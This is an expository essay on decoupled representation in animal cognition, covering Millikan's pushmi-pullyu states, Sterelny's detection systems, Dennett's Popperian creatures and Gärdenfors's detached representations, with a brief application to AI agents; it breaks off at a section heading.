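# Decoupled representation: the step from detection systems to thought, and its use as a test for AI agents

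## What it means to use a representation away from stimulus and response

In the philosophy of mind and the study of animal cognition, a decoupled representation is an internal state that stands for some part of the world and that a creature can use independently of what it is currently sensing, or of any one action it might take. Several philosophers have argued that a creature with such states thinks rather than merely reacts. Others draw the line between reacting and thinking elsewhere, or hold that successful behaviour is enough evidence of thought. The debate began with animals but now also bears on AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, because a program that picks a good action may have compared several actions first or may simply have learned which action usually works.

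A cockroach that feels a gust of air runs away from it. Fine hairs at the rear of its body detect the moving air, which in nature often comes from a lunging predator, and its legs start moving within a fraction of a second. Crickets have the same kind of organ and respond the same way. In *Spatial perception mediated by insect antennal mechanosensory system*, a puff of nitrogen lasting a fifth of a second set off the crickets' escape run.

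A person who has heard rain all night and has to cross the valley in the morning is in a different position. At home, they recall that the lower road dips beside the river and that the river rises some hours after heavy rain, and they conclude that the lower road will be under water by eight. They reach this conclusion without seeing a flood, and it doesn't commit them to any particular action. They might take the upper road, call a colleague who lives on the lower one, move a parked car or stay in bed.

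### Representation and reactive control

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The possibility of being wrong is the harder requirement to meet. A puddle, for example, carries information about last night's rain but cannot be wrong about it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, explains this in terms of truth conditions: any representation portrays the world as being a certain way, and so divides the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that would not.

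The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses biological function to explain how a state inside an insect could be mistaken. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), she takes the function of a type of state or mechanism to be, roughly, what earlier instances of it did that explains why the type still exists. A mechanism can fail to perform its function most of the time. The eyeblink reflex may fire uselessly many times for each speck of grit it keeps out, but its function is still to keep things out of the eye. By the same reasoning, a cricket that bolts from a laboratory nozzle is in a state that has misfired, since crickets still have this response because it got their ancestors away from predators.

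In reactive control, the present input determines the response through a fixed or learned link. The cockroach's link evolved, while Pavlov's dogs learned through training to respond to a bell as they already responded to food. So learning does not by itself take an animal out of reactive control. Neither does elaborate behaviour, as in a well-known case that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett retells in *Brainstorms* (1978). The wasp *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there while she goes in to look around, then comes out and pulls it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to look around again. On one occasion this happened forty times in a row. The wasp seems to be checking carefully, but Dennett argues that the explanation of her behaviour is too simple for her to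 count as clever. A truly clever animal's behaviour would also have a mechanical explanation, but a much longer one.

### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan calls the states at work in many cases of this kind pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. They are directive and descriptive at once. To explain these terms, she starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that a list of groceries can serve as a shopping list, which the contents of the bag ought to come to match, or as an inventory, which ought to match what is already in the bag. A representation is directive if, like the shopping list, it has the function of guiding its user to make the world match it. It is descriptive if, like the inventory, it helps its user in the proper way only when it already matches the world.

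When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come. The call both describes (there is food here now) and directs (come here and eat). A chick doesn't have to combine a belief about food with a wish to eat in order to respond.

The lack of separation is even plainer in ants that clear their dead out of the nest. Wilson, Durlach and Roth (1958), in *Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants*, looked for the stimuli that trigger this behaviour in two species, partly because the response is simple and easy to provoke. Later researchers regarded oleic acid, a product of decay, as the main trigger in one of them. If a live ant is dabbed with the acid, its nestmates will carry it out even though it struggles. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a post on a philosophy blog, uses Millikan's terms to argue that a single state in the ant both registers the corpse and moves the ant to get rid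 of it, which leaves no room for reasoning about means and ends.

Real ants are a little less rigid than the textbook ant. Gordon (1983) found that in colonies of one of the same species, the response to oleic acid varied with social context. *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects*, a review, adds that fatty acids also occur on the seeds and dead insects that many ants eat, so a colony that threw out everything with that smell would throw out food. This weakens the example, but if smell and setting together determine what the ant does, the control is still reactive, with two inputs instead of one.

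Human beliefs and desires are at the opposite extreme. In Millikan's example, someone who believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet can use that belief to keep dry or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. The belief leads to action only when practical inference combines it with a desire. Millikan concludes that pure descriptions and pure directives are more advanced than pushmi-pullyu states, because an animal can't use them until it can make inferences.

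In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that theories like Millikan's, which derive a state's content from its function, cannot maintain this distinction. Artiga argues that if pushmi-pullyu states are added to the core of such a theory, it follows that every representation is a pushmi-pullyu state, including beliefs. If the argument works, it may count more against that theory of content than against the contrast between the ant and the owner of the umbrella, which one can describe without the theory.

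### Two directions of decoupling

The umbrella belief is response-decoupled, meaning it does not have the function of producing any particular behaviour. It is also stimulus-decoupled, meaning it can be active when what it stands for is neither present nor just signalled. For example, its owner can think of the umbrella from the office. A state can have either property without the other.

A state is not response-decoupled merely because the response can be withheld. Millikan (2008) describes newborn rat pups in *Some Different Ways to Think*. For their first few days, the pups turn and suck whenever a nipple touches their face, hungry or not. A few days later they do it only when hungry. On Millikan's reading, the sated pup still perceives the nipple but doesn't suck. Perceiving the nipple still serves only feeding, so the state remains tied to one response, which now also depends on hunger.

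A state can be free of the response but still tied to the stimulus. For example, an animal that sees a boulder might hide behind it, climb it for a view or crack a nut on it, depending on what it needs. But if the animal could not bring the boulder to mind once it was out of sight, it could not then plan a route past it.

Honeybees may supply the reverse case. A forager that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the form of the dance varies with the nectar's location. Millikan cites evidence, collected by the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, that a watching bee first marks the spot on an inner map of its surroundings. The mark can then guide the bee after the dance is over, while the nectar is still far beyond the reach of its senses. But if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the place and collect nectar, the mark still serves one response, and Millikan counts it as a pushmi-pullyu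 state. She assumes that the bee has no other use for the mark, which may be too strict. In a note she mentions that a bee will ignore a dance that points to a place where it has previously met a large body of water, which suggests that bees use the map to screen dances as well as to guide their flights.

The distinction matters because the main accounts of decoupling emphasise different sides of it. Kim Sterelny's grades of control lead up to freedom from the response, while Peter Gärdenfors's "detached" representations are free from the stimulus. Ward (2026) requires freedom from the response even earlier, for a state to count as a directive representation at all. Such a state must help bring about an outcome in a way that is separable from any particular behaviour. The ant's state probably fails this condition and is just a trigger.

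### Craik's small-scale model

A creature could have states that are tied to neither a stimulus nor a response and still never use them to try out possibilities. Someone might know for years that the lower road dips beside the river and never ask what a night of rain would do to it. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early and influential description of this further step in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), dividing it into three parts. A thinker translates an outer process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those to further symbols, and translates the results back into outer events, as when a builder puts up a bridge from a design. By working with symbols, the builder learns something like what they would have learned by putting up a bridge haphazardly and sending a train over it.

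Craik thought machines could have this power too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, combined oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum followed the level of the tide at a given place. The device looked nothing like the sea, but it had what Craik called a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it worked in the same way as the tide in the respects that mattered for the prediction. He hypothesized that nervous systems do the same with patterns of excitation. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arise. Craik admitted that the physiological evidence was scanty, and that any model must break down somewhere because it is a different thing from what it models.

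The reference to the organism's own possible actions matters because a model helps with choosing only if it can take an action as one of its inputs. Kelvin's machine predicted tides but had no choices to make. AI researchers use the term "world model" for an internal model that predicts how the environment will change given an action. Offline simulation means running such a model to see what would follow from an action without taking it.

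### Dennett's inner environment and his ladder of creatures

Dennett reached a similar view starting from behaviourist psychology in "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", a mid-1970s essay reprinted in *Brainstorms*. The law of effect is the rule that actions followed by reward tend to recur. Dennett thought behaviourists had good reason to value it because, like natural selection, it explains well-adapted behaviour without assuming intelligence at the outset. But reward can strengthen only what an animal has already done, yet people and even monkeys often find the right action without having tried it before. For example, a person hands over their wallet the first time they are robbed.

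Dennett's remedy was to keep the law and apply it inside the brain. Suppose a creature has an "inner" environment as well as the outer one it lives in. By this he meant only something in the brain that gives feedback on other events in the brain. A possible action can then be selected or rejected before the creature performs it. Creatures whose inner environments mostly favour what the outer one would also favour will learn faster and get hurt less, so natural selection will preserve them. Dennett described this advantage with a phrase from the philosopher Karl Popper, saying that it "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

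Dennett (1996), in *Kinds of Minds*, described these stages as a tower with four floors. Darwinian creatures owe their behaviour to their genes, and only natural selection improves it. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try out actions in the world and repeat the ones that bring reward. Popperian creatures try out actions internally before trying them in the world. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools from their culture, above all words, to come up with better options and test them better.

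The inner environment need not be a replica of the outer one. Dennett points out that a replica would have to include a little hot stove in your head that burns a little finger in your head. Pilots can learn from a flight simulator or, less well, from a book that explains what may go wrong in the air. Both give them accurate information about consequences in a form they can use to reject bad moves.

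Dennett and Godfrey-Smith disagree about how much it takes to be Popperian. Dennett (1996) allowed bodily reactions such as fear or nausea to act as the filter, as in a rat that falls ill after eating a new food and then avoids whatever looks and smells like it. By this standard, mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates qualify. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) thinks Dennett mishandled his own hierarchy, because if any filtering by experience counts, Pavlovian conditioning is already enough. An internal trial requires something inside the animal that works out what would happen if it did a certain thing. People have that ability, but Godfrey-Smith is not completely sure that any other animal does, though some mammals and birds are possibilities.

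Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, described all four creatures as deliberate caricatures and placed the queasy rat somewhere between the Skinnerian and the Popperian. Its aversion is a simple substitute for a model, and an experimenter can easily trick it. Godfrey-Smith seems to have the stronger argument here. A rat can recoil from a smell without working out what eating would lead to, because the link formed by one bad meal is enough to produce the response. A different experiment in *Kinds of Minds* makes a stronger case for rats. Rats that had explored a maze with no reward in it were later much better at finding something they valued there than rats new to the maze. They had stored the layout before they had any use for it, and this stored layout doesn't seem tied to any one response. The finding doesn't establish whether they then ran through the possible routes in their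 heads.

AI agents raise the same doubt as the wasp at her burrow. Many of them learn by reward, following a software version of the law of effect. After long training, such an agent can have a good action ready for nearly every situation it meets, without comparing actions when it chooses. Another agent might choose the same action by using a world model to predict the results of several options and rejecting those with bad results. On familiar tasks, an observer may see no difference between the two. If an AI agent does well, what else, if anything, must be true of it before we should say that it tried out its options internally?

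## Sterelny's account: from detection systems to states with no fixed response

The Australian philosopher Kim Sterelny has explained in detail what would have to change inside an animal like the cockroach before it had anything like a belief. His book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) describes a series of control systems, each a modification of a simpler one. The series starts with a mechanism that links one cue to one response and ends with states that track some part of the world but don't have the function of producing any particular behaviour. Sterelny calls these states decoupled representations. His definition requires them to be response-decoupled, but not stimulus-decoupled.

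Sterelny's account rests on Godfrey-Smith's view that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with complexity in its environment. This doesn't imply that evolution tends towards intelligence. Browne points out in *The Evolution of the Human Mind* that almost every species that has ever lived was well adapted without being highly intelligent. Spurrett (2015) explains in *The Natural History of Desire* that Sterelny's prediction is conditional: selection will favour certain changes to the simple mechanism if the benefits of finer control outweigh its disadvantages for the animal and if suitable variants arise.

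### From one cue to several

Sterelny calls the simplest mechanism in the series a detection system. His example is the mechanism behind the cockroach's escape run. A detection system takes few resources to build and run, and he thinks an animal can also acquire one through simple associative learning. There may be no pure detection systems. Several of Sterelny's own examples are animals more flexible than the definition allows, so Spurrett treats the detection system as a useful idealisation.

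Detection systems do well in what Sterelny calls an informationally transparent environment, where the cues an animal can sense correspond simply and reliably to the things that matter to it. In other environments, relying on one cue is risky. Some fireflies find mates by approaching the flash pattern of their own species, and predators lure and eat them by producing the same pattern. Some ants recognise invaders by the absence of certain chemical signals. Parasitic beetles get past them by mimicking those signals, and then mimic the gestures that make ants hand over food.

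An environment is translucent when the features that matter to an animal relate in complicated ways to the cues it can detect. The animal may need to respond the same way to things that look different, or differently to things that look alike. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one can be hard to tell apart even though neither evolved to fool the person picking them. Sterelny calls an environment hostile when other living things cause the confusion and benefit from it, as a camouflaged predator does. Browne compares this to pollution. Every animal would benefit if all signals were honest, but each would benefit even more by sending dishonest signals while receiving honest ones.

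Cuckoos make the nest a hostile environment for reed warblers by laying eggs there that can closely resemble the warblers' own. A warbler that relied on colour alone would accept any cuckoo egg of the right colour. According to Sterelny, warblers combine several cues: the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. An egg that appears before the warbler has laid any that season is suspicious even if it looks right. Using several cues to keep track of one feature of the world is called robust tracking.

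A warbler that tracks eggs robustly can still use the result only to keep or reject an egg. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* (Autzen, 2017) therefore groups robust tracking with detection systems, since in both the animal's state leads to a set behaviour. Sterelny had earlier given robust tracking a larger role. According to Metapsychology's review of his previous collection, *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, he spoke of representation, and not just detection, once an organism could follow a feature through different channels. By the standard of his 2003 book, robust tracking improves how the warbler gets information without giving it more ways to use it.

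### From one response to many

A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert. Sterelny calls this response breadth, meaning that one registered feature can help to produce a range of behaviours, depending on what else the animal notices and on its own condition.

When an animal combines robust tracking with enough response breadth, the state that tracks the feature no longer has a fixed response. Sterelny describes true beliefs as a "fuel for success" because they help with many actions without being tied to any of them. An animal that knows where the river is can go there to drink, stay away when it floods or follow it home.

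Sterelny also makes a stronger claim, that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response". The blog post *Decoupled Representation* disputes this with two imaginary animals. One chooses among many responses but uses only the cues in front of it. The other uses long-term memory to settle a single yes-or-no question, such as whether to cross a clearing. The post seems right that the number of responses and freedom from any one response are different, though they tend to occur together. If they were the same, a state with twelve fixed responses, one for each of twelve accompanying cues, would be more like a belief than a memory that bears on one hard choice would be. Response breadth is better understood as evidence that a state is response-decoupled.

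Sterelny wanted the account to bear on a dispute about whether beliefs exist. Eliminativists such as Paul and Patricia Churchland hold that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a bad theory of how the brain works. Sterelny disagrees with them, and also with Dennett's view that such talk interprets behaviour without describing inner organisation. He thinks everyday psychology requires, at a minimum, that people form decoupled representations and represent the goals of their actions. Stich (2004), in *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, finds this puzzling, because no critic of everyday psychology had denied that people do these things. Before Sterelny, nobody had clearly distinguished decoupled representations from other kinds. On Stich's charitable reading, Sterelny noticed a new problem, how such states could have evolved, and offered a solution. If that reading is right, response-decoupled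 states are a minimum condition for belief, and a creature might have them and still fall well short of believing anything.

### Why Sterelny treats wants differently

If recognising an eagle doesn't settle what the monkey does, what the monkey wants might. Sterelny argues that his explanation of how beliefs evolved doesn't extend to wants. Beliefs evolved because the outside world is often confusing or deceptive, but all the parts of one body share an interest in its survival and reproduction, so none of them gains by misleading the others. Selection should make internal signals such as thirst clearer over time. An animal can then get by with drives, which register that the body has departed from its proper balance, and a built-in ranking that decides which drive prevails. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks when it could act on thirst.

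He uses "preference" to mean a representation of a state of the outside world that the creature aims to bring about. He thinks hominids, and perhaps a few other species, have preferences, but that quicker and cruder procedures still control much behaviour even in humans. So his defence of everyday psychology is much weaker for desires than for beliefs.

Spurrett objects that an environment can be translucent without being hostile, as the inside of the body often is. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors, so the body has to combine many uneven signals to register how cold it is. Even with perfect signals, a cold animal would still have to choose between shivering, huddling with others and moving somewhere warmer, each of which has different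 drawbacks. Spurrett concludes that an animal with many options needs some way of ranking them by their likely returns. A later draft, *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018), adds that the inside of the body is somewhat hostile too, since the genes of one individual can have conflicting interests and most large animals house other organisms.

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that drives and preferences are sharply distinct. A basic drive can aim at something outside the body, as the male sex drive does. Many birds and mammals can also acquire new wants. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark, and will learn other behaviours for that reward alone, at least for a while. Papineau thinks people can want more things than other animals mainly because they can represent more things.

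Sterelny's account of belief survives these objections, but they suggest that he separated the two topics too firmly, because a state with no fixed response is useful only to an animal that has some way to choose a response.

### Does decoupling make accuracy more valuable?

An animal watching for predators can raise a false alarm or miss a predator that is there. It loses a little feeding time if it raises a false alarm, but it may be killed if it misses a predator. In his account of belief, Sterelny says that when a tracking state drives one specific behaviour, selection can therefore favour a mechanism that makes more errors, provided they are the less harmful kind. He conjectures that as the state becomes decoupled from the response, there is no longer a reason to guard against one kind of error at the expense of the other, so selection will favour whichever mechanism is more reliable.

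Autzen tests the conjecture with a simple evolutionary model. In the first case, state and behaviour are tightly linked, so the animal flees if it is in an alarm state and otherwise goes on feeding. It gets a payoff of 1 if it does the right thing, 0.5 if it flees when there is no predator and 0.1 if it goes on feeding when there is one. The animal's detection mechanism can be miss-prone or alarm-prone. A miss-prone mechanism raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the occasions when there is no predator and misses 10 per cent of predators. An alarm-prone mechanism has the reverse rates, with 10 per cent false alarms and 5 per cent misses.

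If *p* is the chance that a predator is present, *m* the rate of misses and *f* the rate of false alarms, the expected payoff is 1 − 0.9*pm* − 0.5(1 − *p*)*f*. A miss lowers the payoff by 0.9 and can happen only when a predator is present, while a false alarm lowers it by 0.5 and can happen only when there is no predator.

| Mechanism | False alarms | Misses | Payoff when *p* = 0.5 | Payoff when *p* = 0.01 |
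|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss-prone | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Alarm-prone | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.953 | 0.950 |

The alarm-prone mechanism does better when a predator is there half the time, as Sterelny would predict, but the miss-prone mechanism does better when a predator is there one time in a hundred. Each miss is still as harmful as before, but predators are now so rare that the small harms from many false alarms add up to more than the harm from the occasional miss. With these payoffs, the alarm-prone mechanism does better only when the chance of a predator is above about 0.36.

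Autzen concludes that Sterelny's claim about errors that do little harm, as a general claim, commits the base-rate fallacy by ignoring how common each situation is. The claim holds if predators are as likely to be present as absent, but not in general, because the total harm from an error depends on how often an animal has the opportunity to make it.

The same arithmetic fits the earlier point that a mechanism can misfire most of the time and still have its function. Suppose that a cockroach has the error rates of the miss-prone mechanism and that predators are present one time in a hundred. Roughly five out of six of its escape runs will happen when no predator is there. If predators are present half the time, only about one run in twenty will. The mechanism is equally sensitive in both cases, and only the frequency of predators differs.

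Autzen then loosens the link between state and behaviour. The animal now has many possible behaviours, only some of which avoid predators, and its choice depends on background information as well as on whether it is in the alarm state. Let *a* be the chance that the animal takes some avoiding action when it is in the alarm state, and *b* the chance that it does so when it isn't. In the tightly linked case, *a* was 1 and *b* was 0. With the payoffs used above, reducing the rate of misses now raises the expected payoff by 0.9*p*(*a* − *b*) times the size of the reduction.

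As long as the alarm state makes avoidance more likely, this quantity is positive, so selection favours the more reliable mechanism. Autzen's model supports this part of Sterelny's conjecture. But if the animal's state makes no difference to what it does, then *a* equals *b* and accuracy brings no advantage. Selection for reliability is strongest when state and response are tightly linked, because *a* − *b* is then largest. So the model doesn't support the idea that accuracy starts to matter only once a state is response-decoupled.

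Another limit is the definition of "more reliable". Autzen counts one mechanism as more reliable than another if it makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other. This definition does not rank the two mechanisms in the table, because each is better in one respect. Some other definitions rank mechanisms wrongly. If reliability meant having the fewest misses, whatever the rate of false alarms, then a mechanism that missed 5 per cent of predators and raised a false alarm half the time would count as more reliable than one that missed 6 per cent and raised a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. In Autzen's example, selection favours the second.

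Sterelny also conjectured that animals with decoupled representations have no reason to prefer one kind of error to the other. The model doesn't support this. Loosening the link multiplies the losses from both errors by the same factor, *a* − *b*, so whichever mechanism in the table was better before is still better, but by a smaller margin. However, the model assumes that misses cause greater losses than false alarms whatever the animal is doing. Sterelny may have had in mind a state with many uses, where a false alarm causes a small loss in one use and a large loss in another, so that the losses from the two kinds of error roughly balance over a lifetime. Testing that idea would require a model with separate losses for each use.

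### Finer perception or different wants?

Response breadth is hard to recognise. A vervet that sometimes hides and sometimes merely looks up may be perceiving an eagle about to strike in one case and an eagle far away in the other, with one fixed response to each. It would then have sharper perception than a cockroach, but its states would be no more decoupled from its responses. Sterelny credits this objection in a footnote to Matteo Mameli and Godfrey-Smith. He replies that at least the representation of a martial eagle as such, near or far, has no fixed response.

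Papineau accepts the reply but prefers a different test, which is whether one representation leads to different behaviours when the animal wants different things. An animal that sees a fruit tree may shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. Papineau defines a motivational state as one whose function is to produce some definite effect, such as food or warmth. Belief-like states have no such effect of their own. They supply the active motivational state with information about the circumstances, and so about which response will get the animal what it wants. This test avoids the problem of finer perception, since the tree can look the same on both occasions.

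Using one object in two ways isn't enough to pass the test. An animal might seek a tree's shade because it perceives the shadow and climb the tree because it perceives the fruit, with a separate link between each cue and its response. Frogs seem to work like this. They use different visual information to catch prey, to get around obstacles and to jump away from looming threats, and damage to the visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others intact. Older rat pups, which suck at a nipple only when hungry, don't pass either, since they don't use the touch of the nipple to satisfy any other want.

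Papineau's test also rules out Sterelny's leading example, because a vervet that hides from an eagle, prepares to fight it or keeps watch is trying to avoid harm in all three cases. To pass, the vervet would have to use the same recognition of the eagle for another purpose, such as finding the remains of the eagle's meal.

Whether many animals pass depends partly on how they learn. In stimulus-response learning, an animal associates a stimulus with a behaviour but doesn't register the behaviour's result. In response-outcome learning, it registers the result too. Papineau explains the difference with an animal that has learned to press a lever for food when a bell rings. If it has learned only to link the bell with pressing, it will press whenever the bell rings, but if it has learned that pressing brings food, it will press only when it wants food. A rat that learns in this second way could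 also learn to pull a chain for water when the same bell rings. It would then press when hungry and pull when thirsty, so its representation of the bell would have no fixed response.

Animals limited to stimulus-response learning can still show response breadth. Papineau notes that such an animal could learn to do one thing when it sees a distant fruit tree and another when it sees a near one. This is a strong reason to prefer his test to Sterelny's, which it seems an animal could pass just by having more stimulus-response links.

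The test doesn't rule out reactive control, though, because the rat's brain also registers hunger and thirst. The rat could have learned one link from bell and hunger to the lever and another from bell and thirst to the chain, without registering what either action leads to. That would be reactive control with two inputs, like that of the ants whose response to oleic acid depends on the setting. A better experiment would give the animal a want it didn't have during training. Suppose a hungry rat learns that a lever brings salty food and a chain brings sweet food. Later it runs short of salt for the first time in its life and goes straight to the lever. It couldn't have learned a link from a need for salt to the lever beforehand, so it must have stored something about what the lever produces.

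Papineau's test is also a challenge to Sterelny's view of when decoupling evolved. Despite the vervet example, Sterelny suspects that decoupled representations may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's mental states. Papineau expects them to be much more common. He points out that Sterelny has in effect accepted that rats are capable of response-outcome learning. Sterelny explains certain experiments on rats without crediting them with reasoning, by supposing that they have fairly specific drives and that their learned responses depend on which drive is active. Papineau agrees with that explanation but thinks it implies that rats have a significant degree of decoupling.

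### What Dickinson's rats know about levers

The same researcher, the psychologist Tony Dickinson, also studied what rats know about causes. Rats that receive food after pressing a lever keep pressing only while the food seems to depend on it. If food arrives just as often when they don't press, they stop. Dickinson then made one change, adding a brief event, such as a flash, before each food delivery that didn't follow a press. With this change, the rats did learn to press the lever.

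The rats behave as if they had worked out that food has two causes. The flash accounts for the extra food, and without a flash, food comes only after a press. But a learning process that divides credit among the events before food could produce the same behaviour without any reasoning. Either way, the rats are responding to something subtler than how often food follows a press.

Sterelny argues that even this isn't decoupled representation, because the rats have shown only that they can use what they know to press levers. Papineau agrees, and suggests why they might be unable to use it for anything else. When a rat hears a bell, its perceptual system changes briefly, and other parts of the brain may be able to use the information in that change. The rat's knowledge that pressing brings food is probably not stored this way. It may be nothing more than a tendency to press the lever when hungry,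 in which case it can't guide any other act.

People have knowledge of this kind too. A cyclist may lean at the right moment to turn left but be unable to explain to a beginner what to do. Someone who can state that leaning left turns the bicycle left can also use that fact to teach, to design a bicycle or to work out how an accident happened.

Knowledge stored in habits allows some flexibility. An animal can transfer a learned response to a new signal that it associates with the old one. It can also chain habits together, when the result of one action becomes a reward in itself and a cue for the next. But the animal can use each piece of causal information only in the behaviour that embodies it. Papineau suspects that most animals store most of their general causal knowledge this way, and leaves open whether any apart from humans and their recent ancestors do better.

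So a single rat may have response-decoupled representations of its present surroundings but no such representation of what its actions cause. Dennett's Popperian creatures try out actions internally, and to reject an action it has never performed, such a creature needs to work out what the action would lead to. A tendency to press levers doesn't help with that, even in a rat that can use the sound of a bell in several ways. Papineau accordingly suggests that the important step in evolution was the change from causal knowledge embodied in habits to causal knowledge that a creature represents explicitly and can use in open-ended inference. That change seems a better place to look for the beginnings of thought than the number of responses a representation can guide.

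### Is decoupling everywhere?

The philosopher Wayne Christensen makes a more sweeping criticism in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition* (2009). He argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals, and that Sterelny's definition doesn't capture belief-like representation. On this view, the final stage of Sterelny's series evolved about as early as the nervous system. Christensen doesn't reject the whole theory but proposes to modify and expand its concepts.

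Sterelny's own first example shows how his definition might include so many animals. In cockroaches and crickets, the hairs that sense moving air set off a range of evasive behaviours, as Autzen notes in discussing Artiga's work on these insects. If a state qualifies when it can contribute to several behaviours and other conditions help to decide which, then the insect's state already qualifies to some degree. The same is probably true of most animals with nerves, because a nervous system lets signals from many receptors affect many muscles.

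Sterelny could reply that the insect's behaviours are all forms of escape, so its state still has one function. This is reasonable, since his definition concerns what a state is for, not how many movements it can set off. But by the same reasoning the vervet's state also has one function, because hiding, fighting and watching are all forms of defence. Sterelny would then need a way to decide when several behaviours count as one response. Papineau's test provides one by grouping behaviours according to the want they serve, and probably not every animal with a nervous system would pass it.

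The charge that the definition doesn't capture belief is harder to answer, as bodily arousal illustrates. An animal's arousal rises in response to many different signs of danger. It affects how readily the animal startles, how fast it runs and whether it eats, and none of these is its one proper effect. Arousal thus seems to combine robust tracking with response breadth, yet few people would call it a belief that danger is near. Unlike the belief about Susan's umbrella, it can't combine with other information to yield a conclusion. Sterelny defines a decoupled state mainly as one that doesn't control particular behaviours, and a state can meet that condition and still be useless for inference.

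Walmsley (2022), in a thesis on Sterelny's account, defends it against Christensen and against Akins and Pollon, who argue that Sterelny's simplest control system leaves a great deal of the most basic behaviour unexplained. Walmsley holds that neither criticism calls for major revision, but accepts that they expose some gaps. Sterelny gives few details of how simple control shades into complex control. He also pays too little attention to ongoing coordination, in which an animal continually adjusts its behaviour, so that the boundary between input and output is sometimes indistinct. A walking insect, for example, constantly senses the position of its legs, and each sensation both results from the last movement and guides the next.

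The problem of coordination may go back to the origin of nerves. Spurrett describes a proposal by Fred Keijzer and colleagues that the first function of neurons was to coordinate the body's muscles. Even an animal with no senses would have needed neurons for that. If this is right, the link from one cue to one response is a convenient place to start a theory, but the evolution of nervous systems may not have begun there.

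Walmsley adds ongoing coordination and a fuller account of continuity to Sterelny's theory. These additions make the theory easier to defend as a description of how control can improve, but harder to use for telling which creatures have beliefs. If control shades gradually from simple to complex, an insect's states may be slightly response-decoupled and a rat's more so. To decide whether either animal thinks, one would also need to know what it can do with those states, such as whether it can draw conclusions from them or call one up when the thing it stands for is absent.

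## Representing what is absent: detached representations and emulators

Unlike Sterelny, the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors thinks the decisive step is the ability to represent something that isn't there, regardless of how many actions the representation can guide. He develops the idea in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (1995), largely by comparing animals whose behaviour looks equally clever.

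### The snake, the cat and the mouse

For Gärdenfors, a representation is anything that adds information to what the senses supply. An animal that simply turns towards a light adds no information, so on his view it isn't representing anything. A bird that sees a small object as food adds the conclusion that it can swallow it, and that conclusion may be wrong.

A snake hunting a mouse seems to add very little to what it senses. It strikes by sight, or by sensing the mouse's heat. The bitten mouse usually runs some distance before it dies, and the snake finds it by smell. The snake then finds the mouse's head by touch alone so that it can swallow it. Even if the mouse dies in plain view, the snake follows the scent trail to reach it. Gärdenfors concludes that the snake has no unified representation of a mouse, and perhaps no representation of one at all. Each sense does a separate job and none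 can correct another, so the snake doesn't track the mouse robustly even though it uses several senses.

A cat combines what it sees, hears and smells. When a mouse runs behind a curtain, the cat expects it to come out on the other side, and the cat will wait outside a hole for a mouse it can't sense. Psychologists call this object permanence. The cat's representation of the mouse is to some extent independent of any one sense.

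Gärdenfors calls a representation cued if it stands for something in the animal's present situation or if something in a recent situation triggered it. For example, a cat that hears crunching in a closet and comes to believe there is a mouse inside has a cued representation. Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, also classify the representation of the cat at the mouse-hole as cued, because the mouse's presence nearby prompted it.

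The rule about recent triggers keeps many representations from counting as detached. On Millikan's description, a honeybee's inner mark for distant nectar seemed free of the stimulus, but under this rule it is cued because the bee has just watched a dance. In *Speaking About the Inner Environment* (1995), Gärdenfors counts the dance itself as cued too, arguing that nobody has observed bees communicating about a place without coming from it or going to it.

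### The chimpanzee's stick

A detached representation needs no such cue. Gärdenfors's main example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite mound, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves, returns to the mound and fishes for termites with the stick. When the chimpanzee sets out, the stick it will use does not yet exist. To Gärdenfors, this behaviour seems impossible to explain unless the chimpanzee has a detached representation of a stick and its use.

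That may be too strong, since a chimpanzee could have learned the sequence as a chain of habits. The example also doesn't quite fit his definition. A representation is supposed to count as cued if something recently triggered it, and the chimpanzee has just been at the mound, which may well have triggered its representation of a stick.

Brinck and Gärdenfors have a better test, in which a representation is detached if it could be active when the thing it stands for is absent. A person looking at an umbrella can have a detached representation of it, if they could also think of it from the office. If the chimpanzee did represent a stick, the representation passes, because the chimpanzee saw a mound and no stick. But a chimpanzee that could think of sticks only at termite mounds would also pass, though its surroundings would largely control what it thought about.

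Gärdenfors admits that detachment comes in degrees. Brinck and Gärdenfors divide detached representations by whether they depend on something the animal has met. A rat's map of a maze depends on a real maze, even when the rat is in a distant part of it, whereas a person can fantasize about an object that has never existed. They put the chimpanzee's representation of a fishing stick in the same group as the fantasy, which is debatable, because a chimpanzee that makes good fishing sticks has presumably seen some before.

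### The inner environment and planning

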